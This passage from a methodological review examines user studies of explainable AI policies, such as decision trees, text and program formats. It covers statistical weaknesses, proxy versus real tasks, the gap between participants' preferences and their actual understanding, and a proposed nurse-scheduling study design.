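Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers from the 2016 to 2019 meetings of the main conference on human-robot interaction. Only three used well-designed Likert scales and analysed them properly. More than half didn't report checking the assumptions of their tests, and 18% measured a complex attitude with fewer than four items. About 11% tested several items for one hypothesis without a correction, and when the reviewers applied one, an average of 40% of the results in those papers were no longer significant. The reviewers stress that this doesn't refute any paper's conclusions.

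Gombolay co-authored both 2020 user studies and this review, in which the team acknowledges that its own earlier work had not followed best practice. The two user studies do follow some of the review's advice, such as using several items and checking assumptions. Some of the team returned to the subject in *Concerning Trends in Likert Scale Usage in Human-robot Interaction* (2023).

More recent reviews of explainability research found similar weaknesses. The healthcare review reports an average of 34.5 participants per study and describes such samples as too small for testing hypotheses. *SPHERE* (2025) surveyed 39 papers on human-AI systems, of which only five had more than 30 participants and only one reported Cronbach's alpha. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that many studies omit participants' backgrounds or don't specify what they measured.

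Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found human evaluations in 128 of them, or 0.7%. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part. Many of the 128 just asked participants whether something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously bad explanation.

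The 0.7% figure is probably too low. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study", which both 2020 papers use in their abstracts. They point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Saulières went through 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning individually and found that 55 of them (23%) had a user study. So the two 2020 papers did more than most to support their claims.

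### What better reporting would add

Confidence intervals would be the easiest improvement, because researchers can calculate them from data they already have. The user study *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), for example, reports standardised effects with intervals, calculated by resampling the participants' scores 10,000 times and recording how much the result varied. It also corrects its follow-up tests for the number of comparisons.

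Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. For the study by Paleja and colleagues, it would have fixed in advance which of the twelve tests were central, how many participants the researchers intended to include, and which responses they would remove. Researchers can still run other analyses, but readers can see which ones they added later. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI evaluations, covers these points and also calls for an explanation of any dependence in the data, which would include how researchers paired their scores.

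Equivalence tests would help interpret results that are not significant. When Paleja and colleagues compared the times for the pairwise tree and the pointwise network, p was 0.37. This doesn't show that the two are equally quick, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, say ten seconds per decision, and then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 seconds.

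Showing that two formats are equivalent often takes more participants than showing that they differ. If ratings vary as much as in the invented example and a difference under half a point is negligible, a study would need about 50 participants to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally readable formats are equivalent. Showing equivalence would be worthwhile when one format has another advantage. For example, if a pointwise network were as quick to follow as a pairwise tree, a designer could choose between them on accuracy.

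### A p-value belongs to a comparison

In the abstract they first submitted, Paleja and colleagues claimed that their method produces "interpretable and highly usable models (p < 0.05)". A NeurIPS reviewer objected that it "does not make sense to attach a p value to such a vague statement" and asked for the exact hypothesis. A p-value is calculated for a specific difference, and "highly usable" doesn't specify one. The published abstract now compares the models with neural networks.

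The new wording is better but still broader than the tests support. In these tests, the participants are a sample from a larger group, so a significant result suggests that similar students would also do better with the tree. But the researchers chose a few small models instead of sampling trees and networks in the same way, so the p-value can't show how people would do with other trees or networks. Another tree trained on the same data might be harder to read. To generalise about formats, researchers would need to test many trees and networks and include the variation between models in the analysis.

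The same reviewer asked how large the trees in the user study were, and the supplement says only that they were about as small as the task allowed. The tests therefore support a narrower claim, about students who used very small models to work out choices among three tasks.

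## Does following a policy by hand show that it is usable?

Even this narrower claim matters only if working out a policy's choices by hand is relevant to using the policy. The third NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Paleja and colleagues doubted that it is. The reviewer thought the researchers had given participants the wrong task, but had no complaint about how they ran the study or analysed the data.

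### Nobody calculates a neural network by hand

The reviewer found it unsurprising that participants were faster and more accurate with the small tree, because following it takes far fewer operations than calculating a network's output. In practice, nobody would calculate the network's output by hand, and a nurse with a neural scheduler would read its recommendation off a screen. The reviewer added that nobody would work through a large tree by hand either.

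This is a strong objection to comparing the tree with a network, but a weaker one to measuring how well people follow a tree. A nurse who wants to know why the system put a caesarean second might well trace one path through the tree, and it would matter to her whether that took five seconds or fifty. She would never try to trace a network by hand, so it wouldn't matter to her that doing so takes longer. The results were also less predictable than the reviewer suggests, since participants were not significantly quicker with the pairwise tree than with the pointwise network.

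The reviewer proposed three other tests:

- Does seeing the structure of a tree make it easier to use in a particular application than a model whose workings are hidden?
- If a model has flaws, how likely are users to find them, given its structure and some examples of its decisions?
- How easily can users repair those flaws?

In the first test, the hidden model could be a network or a tree, but it would be better to hide the same tree that other participants can see. A hidden network may give better or worse recommendations than the visible tree. If everyone gets recommendations from the same tree and only some people can see it, any difference in results comes from seeing it.

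The reviewer also suggested asking whether the rules make users more confident in a decision that conflicts with their own judgement. More confidence would be an improvement only when the policy is right. A clear rule could lead a nurse to drop a correct objection, so researchers would need to score good and bad recommendations separately.

Later work comes close to the repair test. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), people play a cooperative cooking game with a computer teammate whose policy is a tree. After a game, they can inspect and change the tree.

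### What did participants think "interpretable" meant?

The reviewer also objected that the questionnaire didn't define "interpretable", so the researchers couldn't know what participants meant by their ratings. The researchers accepted that the meaning was open, but replied that different readings would be a random effect because each participant rated both models. Someone with an unusual idea of interpretability would apply it to both the tree and the network.

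This works for only some differences between people. Suppose half the participants take "interpretable" to mean "easy to calculate" and rate the tree two points above the network, while the other half take it to mean "gives good reasons" and rate the two equally. The tree's average advantage is then one point, which is wrong for both meanings and would change with the share of participants who held each. If everybody took it to mean "easy to calculate", the ratings would agree, but they would measure only how easy the policies are to calculate.

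The reply also fails if, as the supplement indicates, different people rated the pairwise tree and the standard network.

The reviewer agreed that the design was robust to varying interpretations. As a result, the reviewer pointed out, the study can estimate how a random person from the same population would answer when asked whether a model is interpretable, but not whether that person means what the researchers mean by "interpretable". This seems right, although the published paper narrows the problem by naming the two kinds of understanding that the questionnaire covered.

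The researchers also agreed to change their hypotheses. They had called one "ease of validation" and measured it by correct answers. The reviewer thought validation should mean finding and fixing faults, so the researchers proposed "easier to simulate", which accurately describes what participants did. But in the published paper, Paleja and colleagues moved "validate" to the hypothesis about time, which became "quicker to validate". They had also promised to reword the hypothesis about ease of use as the reviewer suggested. The reviewer's version was about use in a particular application, which the study didn't include, so the study could not test the reworded hypothesis. The abstract still calls the models "easier-to-use".

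After reading the reply, the reviewer asked for a couple of sentences explaining that correct answers measure "a very specific definition of interpretability that may be of limited practical use". The published account of the user study has no such warning. The study still did not convince the reviewer, who nevertheless thought that trees are probably easier to use in many situations. This is reasonable, since a study that doesn't measure practical ease of use is not evidence that trees are no easier to use.

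### Matching the claim to the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, offer a way to describe this disagreement. They divide evaluations into three kinds:

| Kind of evaluation | What happens | Example from scheduling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Intended users do the real task, or part of it | Nurses run a simulated ward |
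| Human-grounded | People, often laypeople, do a simplified task | Students trace a choice among three tasks |
| Functionally grounded | A computer measures a proxy, without any participants | A program counts a tree's leaves |

Doshi-Velez and Kim give tracing a policy, which they call forward simulation, as one example of a human-grounded test. They recommend that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". They also describe usable methods as ones that help people accomplish a task, so by their rule the study by Paleja and colleagues supports "easier to simulate" but not "easier to use".

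The earlier trial by Gombolay and colleagues was closer to an application-grounded test, but its nurses did scheduling work with a tree they couldn't see. The students read a tree but did no scheduling work, so neither study shows whether reading the tree helps with scheduling.

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as an open question which features of the real task a simplified task must keep for its results to apply to the real one.

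### Do results on a proxy task carry over?

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with photographs of meals. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the 24 plates and explained its answers either by showing four plates it treated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

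In the proxy task, the researchers told participants the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer from the explanation. In the actual task, different participants saw the AI's answer and had to decide for themselves. The researchers analysed data from 183 people in the proxy task and 102 in the actual task, of whom 65 saw explanations. Each of these people saw both kinds of explanation, in random order.

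| | Proxy: similar plates | Proxy: ingredients | Actual: similar plates | Actual: ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the explanations with similar plates when they predicted the AI's answers, but the lists of ingredients when they made their own decisions. Those who made their own decisions were nevertheless better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates (p = 0.01), so their ratings were a poor guide to their performance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report that the main results held.

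The researchers think a proxy task forces people to study the explanation because they can't answer without it, while someone making a real decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. A third study fits this account. Eleven people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants more attentive.

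This is good evidence that ratings from a proxy task can mislead, but weaker evidence that performance on one can. In both tasks, overall accuracy was about the same with either kind of explanation, so the proxy results were misleading only about how people handled the AI's errors. Because the experiment compared just two kinds of explanation, it can show that a proxy sometimes fails, but not how often. The two groups also received different pay and slightly different explanations.

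Tracing a tree also differs from this proxy task because a tree fully determines the answer, whereas people given the explanations had to guess and predicted only 64% of the AI's answers. But the point about attention applies to trees as well, since participants in a tracing study are required to read the tree and a nurse on a busy ward doesn't have to.

### Who took part, with which models, and for how long?

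Most of these studies used people who were easy to recruit. Paleja and colleagues surveyed university students, while Lage and colleagues and, later, Buçinca and colleagues paid people online. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 explainability papers with human evaluations used college students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors, and that others used only two or three experts. Many did not disclose participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, which matters because a colleague who helped build a tool may want it to do well.

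Whether students are a fair substitute for nurses depends on what the study measures. Choosing among three numbered tasks requires no knowledge of wards, so students may trace such a tree about as well as nurses would, or better if they are more used to diagrams. But they can't tell whether its advice is sensible. In the food experiment, people without AI support were right only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Those who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. An experienced nurse knows much more that would help in judging a recommendation, and would face much more serious consequences for following a bad one.

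Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. If so, the smallest possible tree would be best for students but perhaps not for nurses. A real ward would also need a much larger tree than the one in the students' survey.

The sessions were also short. The food tasks took seven to ten minutes on average, but a nurse might use a scheduler for years. She might memorize the tree, or she might stop reading it after a week.

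Even when a study recruits the intended users, their confidence may not show whether an explanation helps them. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts review real online purchases, 500 in each of seven conditions. With only the details of the purchase, the analysts took an average of 79 seconds per decision. A risk score from a model cut this to 51 seconds. Adding an explanation of the score raised it to between 58 and 67 seconds, depending on the explanation method, without significantly reducing the money lost to wrong decisions. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

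*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, reported that explanations improved accuracy. Half the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15%, weighted mistakes by their cost, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. But because they had so few analysts, they ran the explanation conditions one after another, so practice and tiredness may have affected the times. The explanations also concerned individual decisions by an opaque model, not a readable policy.

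### What tracing studies are good for

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that being able to predict a model's output is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions with it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses prediction as its main measure and calls it a "minimal requirement", but acknowledges that success at prediction may not carry over to teamwork between people and AI. If an explanation doesn't help people predict a model even in a controlled setting, it is unlikely to help them in practice.

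Which view is right depends on the use. An auditor who has to confirm that a tree never leaves an emergency waiting can't use the tree unless she can trace its branches. A nurse may need only a short reason for each recommendation and never have to predict what the policy will recommend. Even for the auditor, a tree that laypeople failed to follow in the laboratory may still be usable, because unfamiliar terms may have been the obstacle.

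Tracing is also practical to study because every question has a correct answer, so researchers don't need an independent measure of schedule quality. Quality is harder to measure. When the same reviewer asked how good the learned schedules were, the researchers replied that they had only the schedulers' decisions to compare against. A tracing study can also isolate a single feature, such as the length of a path, which would be difficult on a ward where many things change at once.

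Researchers can make the task more demanding without making the study much harder to run. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants predict a model's output and also change one fact about a case so that the output changes. The second task is closer to what someone would have to do to repair a policy.

Tracing studies are cheap mostly because of who takes part. Buçinca and colleagues paid 200 people $2 each for the proxy task and 113 people $5 each for the actual task, or $400 and $565 in total. The actual task cost little more, so paying the nurses would be the main expense in a study of nurses.

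### A study that could support a claim of usability

A suitable claim would be that resource nurses run a labour ward better when they can read the scheduling tree than when they get the same recommendations without it. This claim specifies the users, the goal and the setting, as the ISO definition of usability requires. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, a study of such a claim needs a real task, a measure that reflects the task's purpose, real data, real users, and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation.

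The task could be a simulated ward built from hospital records, so that no patient is at risk. At the pace of Gombolay and colleagues' simulation, a twelve-hour shift would take about 30 minutes. Nurses could run two shifts a week for six weeks, with phone calls and other interruptions. None of them should have supplied training data or helped to design the system. In the first week they would work without advice, which would show how good each nurse already is. The researchers would then assign them at random to three groups:

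| Group | What the nurse sees |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | The next task, according to the tree |
| Recommendation and tree | The same, with the tests that led to it and the whole tree on request |
| Recommendation and filler | The same, with an equally long list of true but irrelevant facts about the ward |

All three groups would get their recommendations from the same tree, at the size the hospital would use. The filler group follows Amarasinghe and colleagues, who showed analysts irrelevant explanations to test whether their content mattered. Nurses should not switch groups halfway, because someone who has studied the tree can't forget it.

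The main measure would be delay to patients, weighted by the harm it could do. Doctors and nurses from other hospitals would set the weights beforehand. Agreement with an expert's schedule would be a poor substitute, because good schedulers produce different schedules. The researchers would also record the time per decision and the nurses' satisfaction. They wouldn't ask the nurses to think aloud during these shifts, since that could make them read the tree more carefully than usual.

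Some recommendations should be wrong, for example because the records list an occupied operating room as free. The researchers would count how often nurses accept bad advice and reject good advice. In the fifth week, one operating room would close, to test whether nurses with the tree notice sooner that its rules no longer fit. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) used a similar disruption in a game where people assign kitchen tasks to virtual workers, with or without a tip derived from a learned policy. Partway through, the chef leaves, and players have to abandon habits that used to work.

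At the end, every nurse would look for a flaw planted in the policy and try to repair it. Nurses with the tree could edit it, and the others could add an overriding rule, such as "never start a planned caesarean if only one operating room is free". The researchers would run each repaired policy on new shifts to check whether the repair worked and whether it caused other problems.

A study normally needs 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.5 between two groups. If first-week results had a correlation of 0.7 with later results, adjusting for them would reduce this to about 33 per group, or roughly 100 nurses in all. At six hours each, the nurses would spend 600 hours on the study, compared with about 23 hours for all 200 people in the food proxy task. It would make sense to use tracing tests first to discard unreadable trees, then try the rest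 on laypeople in a scheduling game like the one Bastani and colleagues built, and test only the best candidate with nurses.

The researchers should publish the conditions for success in advance: compared with both other groups, the nurses with the tree must cause less harmful delay and accept no more bad advice, and they must stay within a time limit that the ward considers workable. If they beat the recommendation-only group but not the filler group, having something to read probably made them stop and think, and a hospital could get that benefit without a readable policy.

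## Do people understand best the explanations they like best?

Several experiments have measured both how much people like explanations and how well they understand them, and the explanations people liked best were often not the ones they understood best. A hospital choosing between two ways of displaying a scheduling policy therefore can't rely only on asking its nurses which one they prefer, although this would cost far less than a study on a simulated ward.

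### A driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people recruited online a policy for a self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The policy was a decision tree with three questions on every path. It was not a learned policy, because the researchers took it from a collection of 200 that people had specified for an earlier project. Each participant saw it in one of four formats:

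- a tree diagram
- basic text, which a template generated from the tree
- modified text, with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four contained the same rules, so any difference in the results should come from the presentation.

Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. They then watched four eight-second clips of the car in traffic and predicted what it would do next, choosing from five options each time. After receiving the explanation, they repeated the four predictions. They did not have the policy's numerical inputs, so they had to judge from the clip which branch applied.

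Participants also rated their confidence in each prediction, from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident"). The researchers combined the answers into a score:

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

Here c is the confidence and δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The first sum covers the four predictions made after the explanation, and the second covers the four made before it. Suppose someone starts with two correct and two wrong predictions, all with confidence 0.6, for a total of 0. After the explanation, she gets three right, each with confidence 0.8, and one wrong with confidence 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. Her score is therefore 2 − 0 = 2, out of a possible 8.

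People score higher if they are confident only when they are right, but the score can rise even if their predictions don't improve. Someone who gets every prediction wrong both times, but whose confidence drops from 1 to 0.2, scores 3.2. The number of correct predictions, which the researchers also report, is therefore a useful check.

### The tree helped more, but people rated the text as more useful

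Participants made an estimated 1.26 more correct predictions out of four with the tree than with the modified text (p < 0.001), and 1.14 more than with the basic text (p < 0.01). Compared with the modified text, the combined score was also 2.52 points higher with the tree (p < 0.001) and 1.41 points higher with the program (p < 0.05).

Participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001), although the text helped them less. One of the statements they rated was "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance", so they expected more help from the text.

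Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found text more usable than the tree, but the evidence for this is narrow. The questionnaire covered usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use. Participants rated only the modified text clearly above the tree, and only on usefulness. They rated the tree and both texts easier to use than the program (p < 0.001). Each participant saw only one format, so the study compares ratings from different groups and doesn't show which format people would choose.

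The results varied with people's experience in computer science. The tree's lead over the modified text on the combined score was 2.16 points smaller among people with little experience than among those with more (p < 0.001), and the program's lead over the same text was 1.44 points smaller (p < 0.05). More experienced people also saw a smaller difference in usefulness between text and program.

This may weaken the main finding for non-expert users. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience with computer science. The article doesn't include its full statistical models, but when a model lets an effect vary between groups, the main estimate often applies to only one group. If the 2.52-point lead applies to the experienced participants, the lead among everyone else was only about 0.36 points. The standard errors also suggest that the estimates don't cover the whole sample. The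 estimate of 1.26 extra correct predictions has a standard error of 0.374. With about 58 people per format, the error could be that large only if almost everyone had got either all four predictions right or none. Nurses might therefore gain much less from the tree than the main result implies.

Participants who saw the car crash had a worse attitude towards the system than those who saw it finish (p < 0.05), although the same policy drove the car in both videos. The crash had no significant effect on their prediction scores or on their ratings of usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. The result for trust was inconclusive because the data did not suit the test. So a nurse who sees the scheduler make a bad mistake on her first day might like it less but understand it just as well.

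### Counterfactuals and confidence scores

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more kinds of explanation. The researchers asked 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions about short everyday stories. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Each participant saw one kind of explanation or none. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the study compares types of explanation, not the software that might produce them.

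Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements about how well they could understand and use the explanations. Total scores could range from 30 to 210.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to come first | 177 |
| Similar cases | Three earlier stories with their answers | 172 |
| Sentence | The most relevant fact, in words | 170 |
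| Feature importance | A relevance score for each fact | 167 |
| Expert votes | The percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | A chart with three true-or-false tests | 164 |
| None | Only the suggested answer | 158 |
| Confidence scores | A probability for each answer | 145 |

Participants rated confidence scores significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, and counterfactuals were the only kind they rated significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.012). But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the assistant or how often they followed its advice. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

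Across all participants, the questionnaire score had a correlation of 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy. Squaring these figures shows that the score shared about 31% of its variation with trust and 2% with accuracy. Participants saw a running tally of their results, so even the weak link with accuracy may exist because doing well made them more generous in the questionnaire, rather than because better explanations led to better answers.

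The group that received no explanations still gave an average score of 158, or 5.3 out of 7 per statement, for statements such as "The explanations were useful". These participants may have counted the suggested answers as explanations, but whether or not they did, a high score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

Users may not like counterfactual explanations in every setting. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, describes an experiment in which 1,150 laypeople used an online game that guesses what a player is drawing. Examples of similar drawings made people feel that they understood the system better. Counterfactual examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system, because these examples exposed its limitations.

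### Summaries for teams of robots

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only part of its surroundings. A supervisor needs to know which robots will do which tasks and in what order. The researchers' summary used a table for the assignments and a set of rules for the order. The alternative was a separate flowchart for each robot, which left the reader to work out how the robots cooperated.

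Twenty people answered six questions with each of the two summaries. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts (p ≤ 0.01). But they rated the new summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness (p ≤ 0.04), even though they knew their scores when they gave the ratings. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest preference for the new summary.

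A second experiment, with 21 people, found no such gap. It tested answers to questions such as why two robots had not done a task. The old answers gave only the conditions that must be met first, while the new ones distinguished these from conditions that *may* need to be met. Participants predicted the robots' behaviour much better with the new answers and rated them higher on all seven qualities. The standardised effects on participants' correct answers were 2.16 to 2.96, compared with 0.96 in the first experiment, so perhaps the improvement was large enough for people to notice.

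People don't always notice large differences, though. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained neural policies to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

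| Explanation | Correct | Ease (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next-action description almost as well as the video, but they were right only about half as often with the description. The forecast of rewards had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. Confidence was no better a guide to accuracy. People who saw the next-action description were right 20.8% of the time when they were "very confident".

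### Why liking and understanding come apart

Familiarity is one likely reason people prefer one kind of explanation to another. Most people are used to reading sentences, while a tree diagram may be new to them. Boggess and colleagues suggest that their participants liked the flowcharts because the layout was familiar. Piltaver and colleagues' participants may have preferred tree diagrams to text for the same reason.

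Effort may matter too. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people directed a simulated car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and these came with irrelevant reasons, such as the weather. People took longest with the trees and ranked them last (p < 0.001 for both). Yet they made fewer mistakes in a row with trees than with either other format (p ≤ 0.001). The slower format may have helped them work out what they had got wrong, although the experiment didn't test effort separately.

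The result only partly favors trees, however. People liked sentences best and accepted less bad advice with them than with highlighted images (p = 0.002). In this task, a reader only had to spot an irrelevant reason, which is probably easy in a short sentence. Predicting a car's next move requires following conditions through several steps, and a diagram may make those conditions easier to track.

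People can also overestimate how well they understand something, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth* (*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, 2019). *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people rated their own understanding lower after researchers asked them to apply it. It also cites an experiment in which showing people how a model worked improved their measured understanding but not their sense of understanding. Non-experts may be especially prone to this kind of misjudgment. In an experiment cited in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), AI novices benefited less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

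In interviews for *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), some participants acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the policy's strategy but liked it at least as much as one that did, reasoning that it could be valid for some other policy. They were judging whether the explanation was plausible, but someone who relies on a policy needs to know whether the explanation is true.

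### What ratings are good for

Researchers still rely heavily on ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites reviews that found that many studies measure satisfaction, trust or confidence, and argues that tests of understanding are easier to compare across studies. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding explanations written by a language model to visual ones raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust (p < 0.001 for both), but these ratings don't establish whether people actually understood more.

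Of the two 2020 studies of trees and neural networks, only the one by Paleja and colleagues reported participants' correct answers as well as their ratings, so this problem is more likely to affect the cart-pole study.

Ratings help predict whether people will use an explanation at all. One of Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants preferred to rely on the video and ignored the text explanation. A nurse who dislikes a tree may never open it, however much it would have helped her. Researchers therefore need both ratings and tests of understanding. It would make sense to test people first, tell them how they did, and then ask for ratings. The robot study shows that ratings and test results may still disagree, but participants would at least know how much the explanation had helped them.

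### Does it help to fit the explanation to the person?

If different formats suit different people, a system could choose a format for each user. *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (2023), by Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, describes what is probably an early part of the city-driving experiment, with 17 participants. Most did best with sentences, but five did best with another format. Some participants did worst with the format they liked best.

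These differences may be partly due to chance. Each person saw only a limited number of wrong suggestions in each format, so a few people would probably do best with trees or images even if sentences suited everyone best. To show that a format suits a particular person, researchers would have to test that person again and find the same advantage.

Silva and colleagues went on to build an assistant that adapts to its user. It counts how often each person makes mistakes with each format and how often they ask not to see it again. From these counts it calculates two sets of probabilities for choosing the next format, one based on liking and one on performance. It then predicts whether the person is about to take the right turn, and mixes the two accordingly:

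chance of a format = λ × (chance based on liking) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)

Suppose the assistant would show one user a sentence with probability 0.7 based only on what she likes, and 0.2 based only on how well she performs. If it predicts an 80% chance that she will turn correctly, λ is 0.8 and the probability of a sentence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. If it predicts a 30% chance, λ is 0.3 and the probability falls to 0.35. She is therefore more likely to get her favourite format when a mistake is unlikely.

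Sixty people tested this balanced assistant, each comparing it with one alternative:

| Alternative | How the balanced assistant compared |
| --- | --- |
| Random formats | People preferred it (p = 0.04) and accepted less wrong advice (p = 0.03) |
| Formats chosen only for liking | People accepted less wrong advice (p = 0.02) and took fewer unnecessary steps (p = 0.04) |
| Formats chosen only for performance | No significant difference |
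| Sentences every time | No significant difference |

During the drive, people gave more positive feedback to the assistant that considered only what they liked (p = 0.02). Afterwards, they seemed to think the balanced assistant had suited them better. The researchers suspect that reaching the destination mattered more to them than getting their favourite format.

This is decent evidence against simply giving people what they ask for, although the p-values are not far below 0.05. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because showing everyone sentences worked about as well. The researchers infer that balanced personalisation "will not under-perform" the best single format in a new setting, but a non-significant difference can't establish that. If they divided the participants evenly, only about 15 people made each comparison.

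Personalisation would be most useful where nobody knows yet which format is best. But the assistant could count mistakes only because a route planner supplied the correct turn at every junction, and a labour ward has no equivalent source of correct answers. A hospital could give each nurse a short test during training, on cases with known answers, and let her choose among the formats she had used correctly. This would be safer than asking nurses what kind of learners they are, since Tambwekar and Gombolay found that whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to their predictions or ratings.

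## Do people do the task better when they can read the policy?

A nurse could understand a scheduling tree, and even like it, without running the ward any better. Reading it takes time she could spend on patients, and she may already know most of what it contains. To learn whether reading a policy helps, researchers have to measure how well people do the task. Most experiments that do this use games in which a person works with a computer, because a game's score or finishing time is easy to record.

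### Knowing what a teammate will do next

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. A person and a robot had to build a house together. The robot collected wood and stone, made tools and planks, and left its surplus in a shared chest, but only the person could build.

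The robot's policy consisted of two decision trees, each with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's next job. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people to make sure the robot was helpful. The experiments therefore show what people can do with a small, sensible, readable policy, but not whether a learning method would produce one.

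The first experiment measured situation awareness, which is how well a person grasps what is going on around her. It has three levels:

- Perception is knowing the current state, such as how much wood is in the chest.
- Comprehension is knowing how the robot makes its decisions, such as whether it takes the wood in the chest into account.
- Projection is knowing what would happen next, such as what the player could do to get the robot to chop wood.

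Forty-eight people each watched three games of about ten minutes. In one they saw no explanation, in another a status line giving the robot's current job (such as "Chop Birch Wood"), and in the third the trees with the current path highlighted. Every two minutes the game stopped for multiple-choice questions on each level.

Explanations made no significant difference to perception, probably because everyone could already see both players' screens. Comprehension was better with the status line than with no explanation (p < 0.05), and better still with the trees (p < 0.001 compared with no explanation). Only the trees significantly improved projection (p < 0.05).

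The comprehension result is partly built into the test, since several questions asked which facts the robot used and a tree displays them. Projection is closer to what a teammate needs, but the effect was modest. The type of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation in projection scores, by the same calculation as for the cart-pole ratings. The participants were also only watching, so they could give the trees their full attention.

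### Building the house against the clock

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience played the game themselves. Each built the 89-piece house alone, then built it three times with the robot, once with each type of explanation, in random order. The researchers told them there were three different robots, although the policy was always the same. Half the participants saw explanations of both parts of the policy, and the other half saw only how the robot chose its jobs.

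The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders "experts" and the 13 slower ones "novices" and analysed them separately:

| Group | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | Status line and no explanation | Faster with the status line (p < 0.05) |
| Novices | Status line and trees | Faster with the status line (p < 0.05) |
| Novices | Trees and no explanation | No significant benefit |
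| Experts | Any explanation and none | Slower with an explanation (p < 0.05) |
| Experts | Both parts of the policy and one | Slower with both (p < 0.05) |

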